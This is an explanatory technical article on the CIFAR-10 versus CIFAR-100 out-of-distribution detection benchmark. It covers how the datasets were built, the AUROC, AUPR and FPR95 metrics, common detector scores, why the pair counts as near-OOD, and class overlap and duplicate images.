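# CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 as a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection

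## The two datasets, the detection task and the metrics

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The usual design cannot answer "none of these", so a neural network trained on ten kinds of object will put a photograph of an apple into one of the ten, possibly with high probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such inputs. A detector gives each image an OOD score, which should be higher for images from outside the training classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, argued that detectors are needed because classifiers often fail silently. A medical model, for example, may keep issuing confident diagnoses in cases that should go to a doctor. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks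 and Gimpel with coining the term "OOD detection".

Researchers test an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on images from the classes the classifier was trained on, called in-distribution (ID) data, and on images from elsewhere. The easiest source of OOD images is another public dataset. One common pairing takes the ID images from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from CIFAR-100. Both datasets date from 2009 and contain tiny labelled colour photographs.

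### Two labelled subsets of one collection

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both datasets, which are named after their funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. They drew the images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. According to *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), groups at MIT and New York University had built that collection by spending six months running web image searches for every non-abstract English noun in the lexical database WordNet. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results per noun and shrank the images to 32×32 pixels. Each image was labelled with its search term, so the labels were unreliable.

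Krizhevsky's group paid students to filter the collected images. Each student took one class and went through all the images that the class name and more specific terms ("cargo ship" for ship) had turned up. They kept only photo-realistic images that showed one prominent object and that a person would naturally describe with the class name. The group instructed them that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one. The group then checked every label and removed near-duplicates. It built CIFAR-100 the same way, except that students could keep pictures of several objects when the class name was plural, such as apples or bottles.

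| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 100, in 20 superclasses of five |
| Images | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | 500 |
| Test images per class | 1,000 | 100 |
| Training / test total | 50,000 / 10,000 | 50,000 / 10,000 |

The ten CIFAR-10 classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 covers a much wider range, including flowers, furniture, fish, people and landscapes, but it also has a superclass of large carnivores (bear, leopard, lion, tiger, wolf) and two of vehicles. According to Krizhevsky's web page for the datasets, "automobile" in CIFAR-10 covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither covers pickup trucks, which are a separate class in CIFAR-100.

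In the 2009 report that introduced both datasets, Krizhevsky describes the CIFAR-100 classes as mutually exclusive with those of CIFAR-10 and suggests using them as "negative examples" for CIFAR-10. This exclusivity comes from the class definitions and the instructions given to the student labelers. Krizhevsky did not report any image-by-image check across the two sets.

### The task

A researcher trains a classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and their ten labels, then freezes it. The network processes the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, and the detector computes an OOD score for each image. A good detector gives the CIFAR-100 images higher scores. Because both datasets were drawn from the same collection by the same procedure, differences in image format or resolution offer little help, and the detector must rely mostly on image content.

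The classifier does not train on any CIFAR-100 images. It is not given their class names or told that they are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers use their OOD status only at the end, to evaluate the detection scores, and the standard evaluation ignores the CIFAR-100 class labels (apple, wolf, lamp). Some methods do train on examples labelled as OOD, a practice called outlier exposure, but those examples are supposed to come from different classes than the test images.

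"CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100" names the ID dataset first, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did in their tables, which list each pair under the heading "In-Distribution / Out-of-Distribution". The reverse, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, starts from a hundred-class classifier and is a different and harder task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, on each dataset. It classified 95.06% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 77.25% of those from CIFAR-100, so the detector in the reverse pairing relies on a less accurate classifier.

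The field's shared benchmark software is OpenOOD, an open-source codebase that Yang, Wang and colleagues (*OpenOOD*, 2022) built because papers had been choosing their own test sets and preprocessing images differently. Version 1.5 reserves 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and scores the other 9,000. OpenOOD is still the usual reference point. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) follows its rules when testing a new way of estimating uncertainty, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) runs its detector on the ResNet-18 networks that come with the software.

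### From scores to a percentage

A detector flags an image as OOD if its score is at least a threshold λ. The choice of λ trades missed OOD images against falsely flagged ID images, so the headline number in most papers is a metric that needs no threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image has a higher score than a randomly chosen ID image. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

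Six images are enough to compute an AUROC by hand. The OOD score here is one minus the classifier's highest class probability, so an unsure classifier produces a high score. In this invented example, three CIFAR-10 images score 0.40 (a blurry cat), 0.05 (a truck) and 0.01 (a ship), and three CIFAR-100 images score 0.60 (an orchid), 0.45 (a lamp) and 0.03 (a wolf that the classifier gives a 97% probability of being a dog). Matching each CIFAR-10 image with each CIFAR-100 image gives nine pairs.

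| | Cat, 0.40 | Truck, 0.05 | Ship, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orchid, 0.60** | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| **Lamp, 0.45** | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| **Wolf, 0.03** | wrong order | wrong order | correct order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 7/9 (77.8%). A tie would count as half a correct pair. The full benchmark uses the same calculation on 10,000 × 10,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 90% means that 10 million of the 100 million pairs are in the wrong order.

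The metric is also the area under a curve, which is why its name includes "area". The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of OOD images caught) against the false positive rate (the share of ID images wrongly flagged) as λ falls from above every score to below them all. Each OOD image that λ passes raises the true positive rate, and each ID image raises the false positive rate. Here the curve climbs to 2/3 with the orchid and the lamp, moves right twice for the cat and the truck, climbs to 1 with the wolf, and moves right once more for the ship. The area underneath is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3, which is 7/9 again.

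AUROC depends only on the ordering of the scores, so taking logarithms or stretching the scale does not change it. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the two classes and flipping the sign of every score also gives the same AUROC, so either class can be called positive.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on which class counts as positive. Precision is the share of flagged images that are positive, recall is the share of all positives that are flagged, and the AUPR averages precision as the threshold moves and recall rises. Suppose a detector scores three out-of-distribution (OOD) and three in-distribution (ID) images, and the OOD images rank first, second and fifth from the top. With OOD as the positive class, the precisions at those ranks are 1, 1 and 3/5, which average 87%. With ID as the positive class, counting from the lowest score upward, the precisions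 are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 81%. The AUPR also depends on how many images of each kind the test contains, since a random detector scores roughly the share of positives. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested CIFAR-10 against a larger set of scene photographs, chance level was 33% with ID as the positive class and 67% with OOD. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets have 10,000 images each, so chance level is 50% either way, and the AUPR adds less on this pair than it does elsewhere.

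The third metric, FPR95, does fix a threshold. It is the error rate on the negative class when λ is set so that the detector correctly classifies 95% of the positive class. In the toy example, the positive class is the three OOD images, so the detector must flag all three to reach 95%. Flagging the wolf requires lowering λ to 0.03, and the detector then also flags the cat and the truck, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. Papers that treat ID images as the positive class would report 33% for the same six scores. Lower is better in either case.

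FPR95 is sensitive to the few hardest images and can change a lot while the AUROC barely changes. For CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports one detector with an AUROC of 87.19% and an FPR95 of 53.09%, and another with an AUROC of 88.66% and an FPR95 of 40.79%.

### Five ways to score an image

The metrics work with any score. The five scores below are the ones that papers on this pair compare most often. All five are post-hoc, meaning they need a trained classifier but no retraining. Their inputs come from the network's last two layers. The last layer outputs one raw number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$, and the layer before it outputs the feature vector $z(x)$, which has 512 entries in a ResNet-18. Many papers define their scores so that high means ID, but the versions here have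 the sign reversed where necessary so that high always means OOD.

**Maximum softmax probability (MSP).** The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is the largest of them with a minus sign:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}, \qquad S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline relies on the intuition that a classifier should assign a lower probability to its top class when an image is unfamiliar. They acknowledged that this probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own. For example, when they fed random noise to a classifier for handwritten digits, it still gave its top class a probability of 91%. But the probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, which is enough to rank them.

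**Maximum logit.** This score skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$$

The maximum logit measures the strength of the evidence for the best class, regardless of the evidence for the others. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where an ordinary image may get a low top probability because several similar classes share the total. With ten fairly distinct classes, this problem hardly arises. In the paper's CIFAR-10 set-up, the average AUROC rose from 90.08% with MSP to 90.22% with the maximum logit, while for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene it rose from 76.0% to 85.8%.

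**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combined all the logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, with $T = 1$ as the standard setting. The intuition is that training raises the total evidence for familiar images, which lowers their energy and leaves foreign images with higher energy.

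Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For example, if one image has a top logit of 12 and nine others of 2, and another has a top logit of 8 and nine others of −2, the gap is 10 in both. Both therefore get the same top probability, 99.96%, and MSP cannot separate them, but their energies are about −12 and −8. Liu and colleagues found a similar real pair, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number photograph from the SVHN dataset, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high largest logit, so the two terms partly cancel.

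Energy has a cleaner theoretical basis than MSP, but it does not always detect OOD images better on CIFAR-10. With ten classes and $T = 1$, the energy with its sign flipped always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log 10 (about 2.3), so the energy and maximum-logit scores are closely related. Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% by replacing MSP with energy, but their six OOD datasets did not include CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues later averaged over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They got AUROCs of 88.03% for MSP, 87.58% for energy and 87.52% for the maximum logit, differences about as large as the spread between their three training runs.

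**Mahalanobis distance.** The remaining two scores ignore the logits and measure distance in the feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all ten, and scored an image by its distance to the closest class:

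$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (z(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x) - \mu_c)$$

The score is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class centre, with differences counting more in directions where features of the same class vary little.

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, all ten with the same shape. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that such clouds would give class probabilities of exactly the form a softmax layer computes. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax layer can also sit on top of features that are far from Gaussian. The name also covers a fuller version of the detector, which adds a small perturbation to the input and combines distances from many layers. It raised Lee and colleagues' AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 93.92% to 99.14%. Zhang and colleagues list a last-layer and a multi-layer variant separately, and on their average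 over CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the last-layer score reached 84.20% and the multi-layer one 60.43%, so a refinement that helps on house numbers can hurt on photographs of animals and furniture.

**K-nearest neighbours (KNN).** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested whether the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution, found that they did not, and dropped the assumption. They rescaled every feature vector to length one and measured the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

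$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{z(x)}{\lVert z(x) \rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the rescaled feature vector of that training image. An image counts as out-of-distribution if few training images lie near it. For CIFAR-10 they used $k = 50$, one per cent of the 5,000 training images in a class, and set the threshold from ID data alone. In the 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, KNN reached 90.64%, the highest of the five scores.

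Sun and colleagues also tried KNN on a network they trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, KNN wrongly accepted 2.42% of the SVHN house numbers and 38.83% of the CIFAR-100 images.

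## Why the pair counts as near-OOD and why it became a standard test

An image can differ from a classifier's training data through semantic shift, where it shows something outside the training classes, or covariate shift, where it shows a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. Test data may differ from training data in the attributes that determine an image's class label or in those that can vary without changing it. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a classifier not trained on bicycles, while known objects at night are a covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also counts new backgrounds, different sensors and adversarial perturbations as covariate shift.

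CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 has a lot of semantic shift and very little covariate shift. By Krizhevsky's definitions, every CIFAR-100 class is new to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, though some are closely related to CIFAR-10 classes, which is a separate problem. The two datasets share a source and selection procedure, so their photographs look similar.

New classes are hard to detect when their images are similar in style to the training images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) compared semantic and covariate shift using real images and sketches of the same classes. The classifier was trained on real images of one group of classes, A. The OOD sets were real images of the remaining classes, B (semantic shift only), sketches of A (covariate shift only) and sketches of B (both). Real images of B were the hardest to detect and sketches of B the easiest. When CIFAR-10 is the training set, CIFAR-100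 corresponds to the real images of B.

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call a pair of distributions near-OOD when they are meaningfully similar and far-OOD when they are unrelated. They argue that near-OOD matters more in practice, because a diagnostic system will often see patients with an unusual combination of diseases (near) and only rarely the output of a broken sensor (far). For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual far-OOD set is SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers.

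### Test sets with resizing artefacts

Early test sets for CIFAR classifiers were much less controlled for covariate shift. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, used images from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The images were either cropped to 32×32 patches or shrunk whole to that size. The paper also used sets of pure random noise.

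In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) noticed that the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets in common use contained artificial noise from broken image operations. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, the quickest way to shrink an image, keeps one pixel out of many and discards the rest, which leaves jagged edges that properly averaged images don't have. To check how much the noise mattered, the team built a detector with no neural network. It measures an image's total variation, roughly the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and compares it with the typical value for the training images. The detector picked out the popular resized sets but failed on new versions that the team had resized correctly.

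*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) reports a more controlled version of the experiment, which keeps the LSUN photographs and the detectors fixed and changes only the interpolation method. Scores varied widely between methods, and the existing detectors had unusually low false positive rates with nearest-neighbour interpolation. A high score on those sets may therefore depend more on the image library used to resize the photographs than on the detector.

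Experimenters do not need to resize CIFAR-100, so they cannot make this mistake. Whether the two datasets match at the pixel level is a separate question that can be tested empirically.

### How well the pixel statistics match

Generative models learn the distribution of the training images without using class labels. Some of them can compute a likelihood for any image, so an obvious way to detect OOD images is to flag those with low likelihood. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Glow, an invertible network that gives an exact likelihood. Trained on CIFAR-10, Glow reached an AUROC of 51.7% against CIFAR-100 and 8.8% against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The SVHN result is far below the 50% expected by chance, because the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 91% of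 pairs.

Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute this to low-level features, and three of their checks support the explanation. A convolutional network trained on any set of photographs learns how neighbouring pixels relate, and these relations make up most of the likelihood. Photographs of house numbers are smoother than photographs of animals, so they get high likelihoods whatever the network was trained on.

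- They took the difference between each pixel and the average of its 3×3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. This crude score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood.
- They mixed pairs of images by combining the Fourier amplitudes of one with the phases of the other. The mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood followed the image that supplied the amplitudes (correlation above 0.8, against less than 0.05).
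- They trained separate Glow networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The likelihoods from any two of these networks had a rank correlation above 0.96.

Raw likelihood measures low-level image statistics fairly well, so it can test whether the shared source of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 makes those statistics similar. With the sign reversed, it separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 91%. It separates CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 52%. This is the best evidence that drawing both datasets from one collection controls for low-level differences.

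The match isn't perfect, though. Schirrmeister and colleagues also corrected the likelihood for how well PNG compresses each image. The corrected score gave an AUROC of 57.3% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 44.1% on the reverse pair. If a score ranked all images the same way regardless of the training set, swapping the two datasets would turn 57.3% into 42.7%, which is close to the observed 44.1%. The CIFAR-100 image therefore scores as more out-of-distribution than the CIFAR-10 image in 56–57% of pairs, whichever dataset the network trained on, so the difference must lie mostly in the images themselves. Sampling noise can't explain it, since with 10,000 images on each side the standard error of an AUROC near 50% is only about 0.4 points.

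The source of the difference is less clear, but it may be subject matter. CIFAR-100 includes landscapes and some pictures of several objects. When Winkens and colleagues grouped classes by how often a classifier confuses them, they found that apples and oranges were closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes. In any case, single-number scores a few points above chance cannot explain detectors that reach around 90%, though a detector that combined many pixel statistics could probably do better than those scores.

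### Generative models that do better than chance

If low-level features dominate the likelihood, one remedy is to subtract them. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a second Glow network on 80 Million Tiny Images, as a stand-in for photographs in general, and scored each image by

$$\log p_{\text{in}}(x) - \log p_{\text{g}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the CIFAR-10 model, $p_{\text{g}}$ is the general one, and a low value means OOD. Whatever the two models have in common cancels out. Another remedy uses the structure of Glow, which processes an image at three successive scales, each adding its own term to the log-likelihood. The last scale mostly encodes the overall shape of the object, so they tried that term alone. They also added an outlier loss, which trains the CIFAR-10 model to give Tiny Images pictures a lower likelihood than the general model gives them.

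| Score from the CIFAR-10 model | AUROC vs CIFAR-100 | AUROC vs SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 51.7% | 8.8% |
| Last scale only | 60.0% | 92.9% |
| Ratio to the general model | 66.8% | 93.9% |
| Raw likelihood, with outlier loss | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| Last scale only, with outlier loss | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Ratio to the general model, with outlier loss | 84.5% | 98.6% |

Cancelling the low-level part nearly solves SVHN detection but helps only a little on CIFAR-100. The large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from adding the outlier loss, even when the score is plain likelihood. CIFAR-100 is a subset of Tiny Images, which also supplied the training outliers, so 85% overstates what a model trained only on CIFAR-10 could do.

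Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, at first had the same problem. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 55.8% for diffusion likelihood on the pair and 61.8% for DDPM-OOD, which measures how accurately the model reconstructs a noisy image. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains mathematically why reconstruction error is a weak signal. The average gap in error between OOD and ID images is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second is the difference in how inherently hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, and it can be positive or negative. If the OOD images are easier to denoise, the second term can outweigh the first, and the model then reconstructs OOD images better than ID images.

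EigenScore instead estimates how widely the possible clean originals of a noisy image are spread in the few directions where the spread is largest (the leading eigenvalues of their covariance). With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the spread should be larger for images from outside that dataset. Shoushtari and colleagues reached 88.4% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 with EigenScore, without using class labels or outliers. A year later, Javid and colleagues measured 88.0% for it and 87.6% for DUO, which combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features to small changes in the input.

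These improvements are large, but in the later comparison EigenScore does worse on SVHN (81.0%) than on CIFAR-100, so a far-OOD set is not the easier one for every detector. On the reverse pair, the two methods reach only 64.2% and 65.7%.

### Measuring nearness with the confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues wanted to measure how near a pair is without relying on any detector, since calling a pair near-OOD because detectors do badly on it would be circular. Of the two existing options they considered, the openness score only counts the classes in the training and test sets, so it ignores visual similarity, and pixel-by-pixel comparison recognises only near-identical images. They instead proposed the confusion log probability (CLP), which measures how often a classifier trained on both datasets would still mistake an OOD image for an ID class.

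The calculation starts with a joint classifier. Winkens and colleagues trained five ResNet-34 networks, differing only in their random initial weights, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, the scene collection Places365 and random noise together. That made 486 classes, all sampled equally often. For a test image $x$, they averaged the five networks' probabilities for each class $k$:

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \hat p^{\,j}(k \mid x)$$

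They then added up these averages over the ID classes $\mathcal{C}_{\text{in}}$, which gives the probability that the image belongs to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The last steps are to average over all test images in the OOD set $\mathcal{D}$ and take the natural logarithm:

$$\text{CLP}(\mathcal{D}) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

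If the networks assigned three leopard pictures total CIFAR-10 probabilities of 30%, 10% and 3.5%, the average would be 14.5%. Its logarithm is −1.93, the value that Winkens and colleagues report for the real leopard class. Values closer to zero mean that a class is nearer to CIFAR-10. Logarithms are hard to read, so the table converts the published ranges back into probabilities.

| Pair (ID first) | CLP by OOD class | Probability of an ID class |
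|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% |

The CIFAR-100 class least similar to CIFAR-10 is about as close to it as the most similar SVHN digit. Averaged over whole datasets, the networks assigned 8.9% of CIFAR-100 and 0.03% of SVHN to CIFAR-10 classes.

CIFAR-100 ranges from classes that the joint classifier almost never confuses with CIFAR-10 classes to one that it confuses nearly half the time. Winkens and colleagues therefore label CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 "Near & Far" and keep plain "Near" for the reverse pair, where every OOD class has a moderate CLP. OpenOOD and most later papers file both pairs under near-OOD. The finer label is more accurate, and detection difficulty also varies by class. Detectors find oak trees, which have a CLP of −5.34, much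 more easily than leopards, on which the baseline detector of Winkens and colleagues did worse than random guessing. Much of the field's progress on the pair has to come from classes like leopard.

CLP needs labelled OOD images for training, so it can describe a benchmark but cannot detect unknown inputs. It is also less reliable for ranking far-OOD datasets. The joint classifier was almost always right about SVHN, scenes and noise, and Winkens and colleagues concede that the order among them depends on how well calibrated its tiny probabilities are.

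CIFAR-100 classes can also be graded by their names. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) splits them into ten groups by how close each name is to the CIFAR-10 names in a set of word vectors computed from Wikipedia and news text. Groups with closer names were generally harder to detect. But classes that look alike can have dissimilar names. The word vectors put "streetcar" in the second least similar group, yet one of the worst mistakes of the detector that Winkens and colleagues trained was to take a streetcar for a truck. Confusion between images therefore seems a better guide for a test of image detectors.

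### How the pair came into use

Most of the first OOD detection papers did not follow Krizhevsky's suggestion to use CIFAR-100 classes as negative examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on scene photographs. Liang, Li and Srikant used both CIFAR datasets as ID data but never used one as OOD data for the other. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, reused Liang, Li and Srikant's cropped and resized OOD sets, including the faulty resizing.

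Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) made early use of the pair in their work on outlier exposure. They trained networks with Tiny Images pictures as known outliers, after removing the CIFAR images, so CIFAR-100 was a natural check on whether the training carried over to classes not seen in training. Their classifier reached 93.3%, and their generative model, also trained with outliers, reached 68.5%.

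By 2020 several groups wanted the pair for a different reason, which was that the other tests had become too easy. Tack, Mo and colleagues called for OOD images that simple statistics cannot detect. Schirrmeister and colleagues needed a case where only the objects differ. Winkens and colleagues collected the published AUROCs of that time, and a selection makes the problem plain:

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN |
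|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.2% | 99.1% |
| Gram matrices | 79.0% | 99.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.3% | 98.4% |
| Contrastive training (Winkens and colleagues) | 92.9% | 99.5% |

The Gram matrix method, which checks whether pairs of feature channels respond together as they did in training, ties for first place on SVHN but comes last on CIFAR-100. Testing on SVHN alone would have missed this weakness. Four of the six methods are within about a point of each other on SVHN, where there was almost no room for improvement, but the same four are spread over 14 points on CIFAR-100.

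OpenOOD then made the pair a routine test by setting CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as its near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Newer papers sometimes adapt the pair. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a test on a fixed set of 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10, about 5,000 images, to get what it calls a pure semantic shift. Removing the classes closest to CIFAR-10's makes the test cleaner, but presumably also easier.

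Convenience also helped. Both datasets are free and small, and a ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10 with little enough compute that a group can repeat the run several times. The images are the same size, so one network can take both without any preprocessing decisions. The two test sets are also balanced. Small size matters even more for slow detectors. Javid and colleagues timed EigenScore at 9.48 seconds per image on one data-centre GPU, so scoring the 20,000 test images one at a time would take about 53 hours.

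## Overlapping classes, ambiguous images and the highest score possible

The CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 test counts every CIFAR-100 image as out-of-distribution. That is fair only if no CIFAR-100 image shows a CIFAR-10 object, but the two datasets are mutually exclusive mainly because of how objects were named. The student labelers used the name a person would naturally give the object, so a leopard belongs under "leopard", although it is a cat in the wider sense, and a wolf does not belong under "dog". Everyday names were not enough for vehicles, so the makers added some explicit rules. Krizhevsky, for example, excluded pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck", but there is no such rule for vans.

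A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can learn these rules only from the labeled images, and only as far as the labelers followed them.

### The hard cases

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, examined individual mistakes. They fine-tuned a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-100. They then picked the CIFAR-10 test images that the network scored as least out-of-distribution and matched each with the most similar CIFAR-100 image. This reverses the roles of the two datasets, but if two classes share pictures, they overlap whichever dataset the network is trained on.

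Some of the worst mistakes were labelling errors. The CIFAR-10 test set has a fox labelled "cat", a kangaroo labelled "deer" and a tractor labelled "truck". Most of the rest involved vehicles, and Fort and colleagues concluded that a few class pairs really do overlap in meaning, which limits how well any model can score. The table lists the CIFAR-100 classes that could most plausibly belong in CIFAR-10.

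| CIFAR-100 class | Nearest CIFAR-10 class | What separates them on paper | What the images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup truck | Truck | A written exclusion | Similar vehicles in both classes |
| Bus | Automobile | Everyday names | Vans in both classes, many of them under "automobile" |
| Streetcar | Truck, automobile | Everyday names | The transformer took trucks and automobiles for streetcars |
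| Tractor | Truck | Everyday names | At least one tractor labelled "truck" |
| Fox | Dog, cat | Everyday names | At least one fox labelled "cat" |
| Wolf | Dog | Everyday names | Similar build and coat |
| Leopard | Cat | Everyday names | Confusing even to a classifier trained on both datasets |
| Tiger | Cat | Everyday names | Similar build, distinctive stripes |

At 32×32 pixels, the wolves in CIFAR-100 can be hard to tell from the dogs in CIFAR-10, but a sharper photograph would usually show which animal it is. Higher resolution would not help with vans, because the labelers put them in both datasets.

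Researchers disagree about how many CIFAR-100 classes overlap with CIFAR-10. Some benchmarks count none as overlapping. At the other extreme, *Don't Collapse Your Features* treats bear and fox as too close to "dog" and "cat", and its stricter test set keeps only 50 of the 100 classes.

### Relabelling the test images

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) cleaned up the other usual OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They objected to benchmarks that reward a model for telling CIFAR dogs from ImageNet dogs. They first moved whole classes to the ID side, such as Chihuahua and golden retriever from Tiny ImageNet. Then they filtered the remaining classes by hand for images that happened to contain a CIFAR-10 object. In all, they relabelled 1,207 of 10,000 images in Tiny ImageNet, 1,305 of 36,500 in Places365 and two of 10,000 in LSUN.

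Yang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 classes disjoint from those of CIFAR-10 and keep all 10,000 test images as OOD. That is defensible going by class names alone, but they did not apply their second step, which was meant to catch what class names miss. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses this split, with CIFAR-100 as one of the OOD test sets for its CIFAR-10 benchmark.

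Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) name the two kinds of error in *ICONIC-444*. In categorical contamination, an OOD class overlaps an ID class or is a subset of it. In incidental contamination, an ID object appears in an image labelled as something else, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky. Their examples come from ImageNet, but they also list contamination as a weakness of the CIFAR benchmarks. Pickup trucks are the obvious categorical case for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. Incidental cases would most likely be in landscape classes such as road, sea and cloud, although the requirement of one prominent object per image should have limited their number.

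Relabelling can change scores a lot, but it can't fully explain why the ODIN detector had an AUROC of 99.8% on the old Tiny ImageNet test and 88.8% on the relabelled one. Even if every relabelled image had scored as more out-of-distribution than every image left in the OOD set, moving those 1,207 images could only have lowered the AUROC to about 89.0%. The images themselves must also have changed, and the likely reason is the resizing artefacts in the older sets.

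### Duplicates

Krizhevsky's group removed near-duplicates by comparing pixels, but missed some. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, searched for the nearest training image to each test image in a neural network's feature space. They found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate in the training set of the same dataset. They published new versions of the test sets, called ciFAIR, that replace the duplicates with new images.

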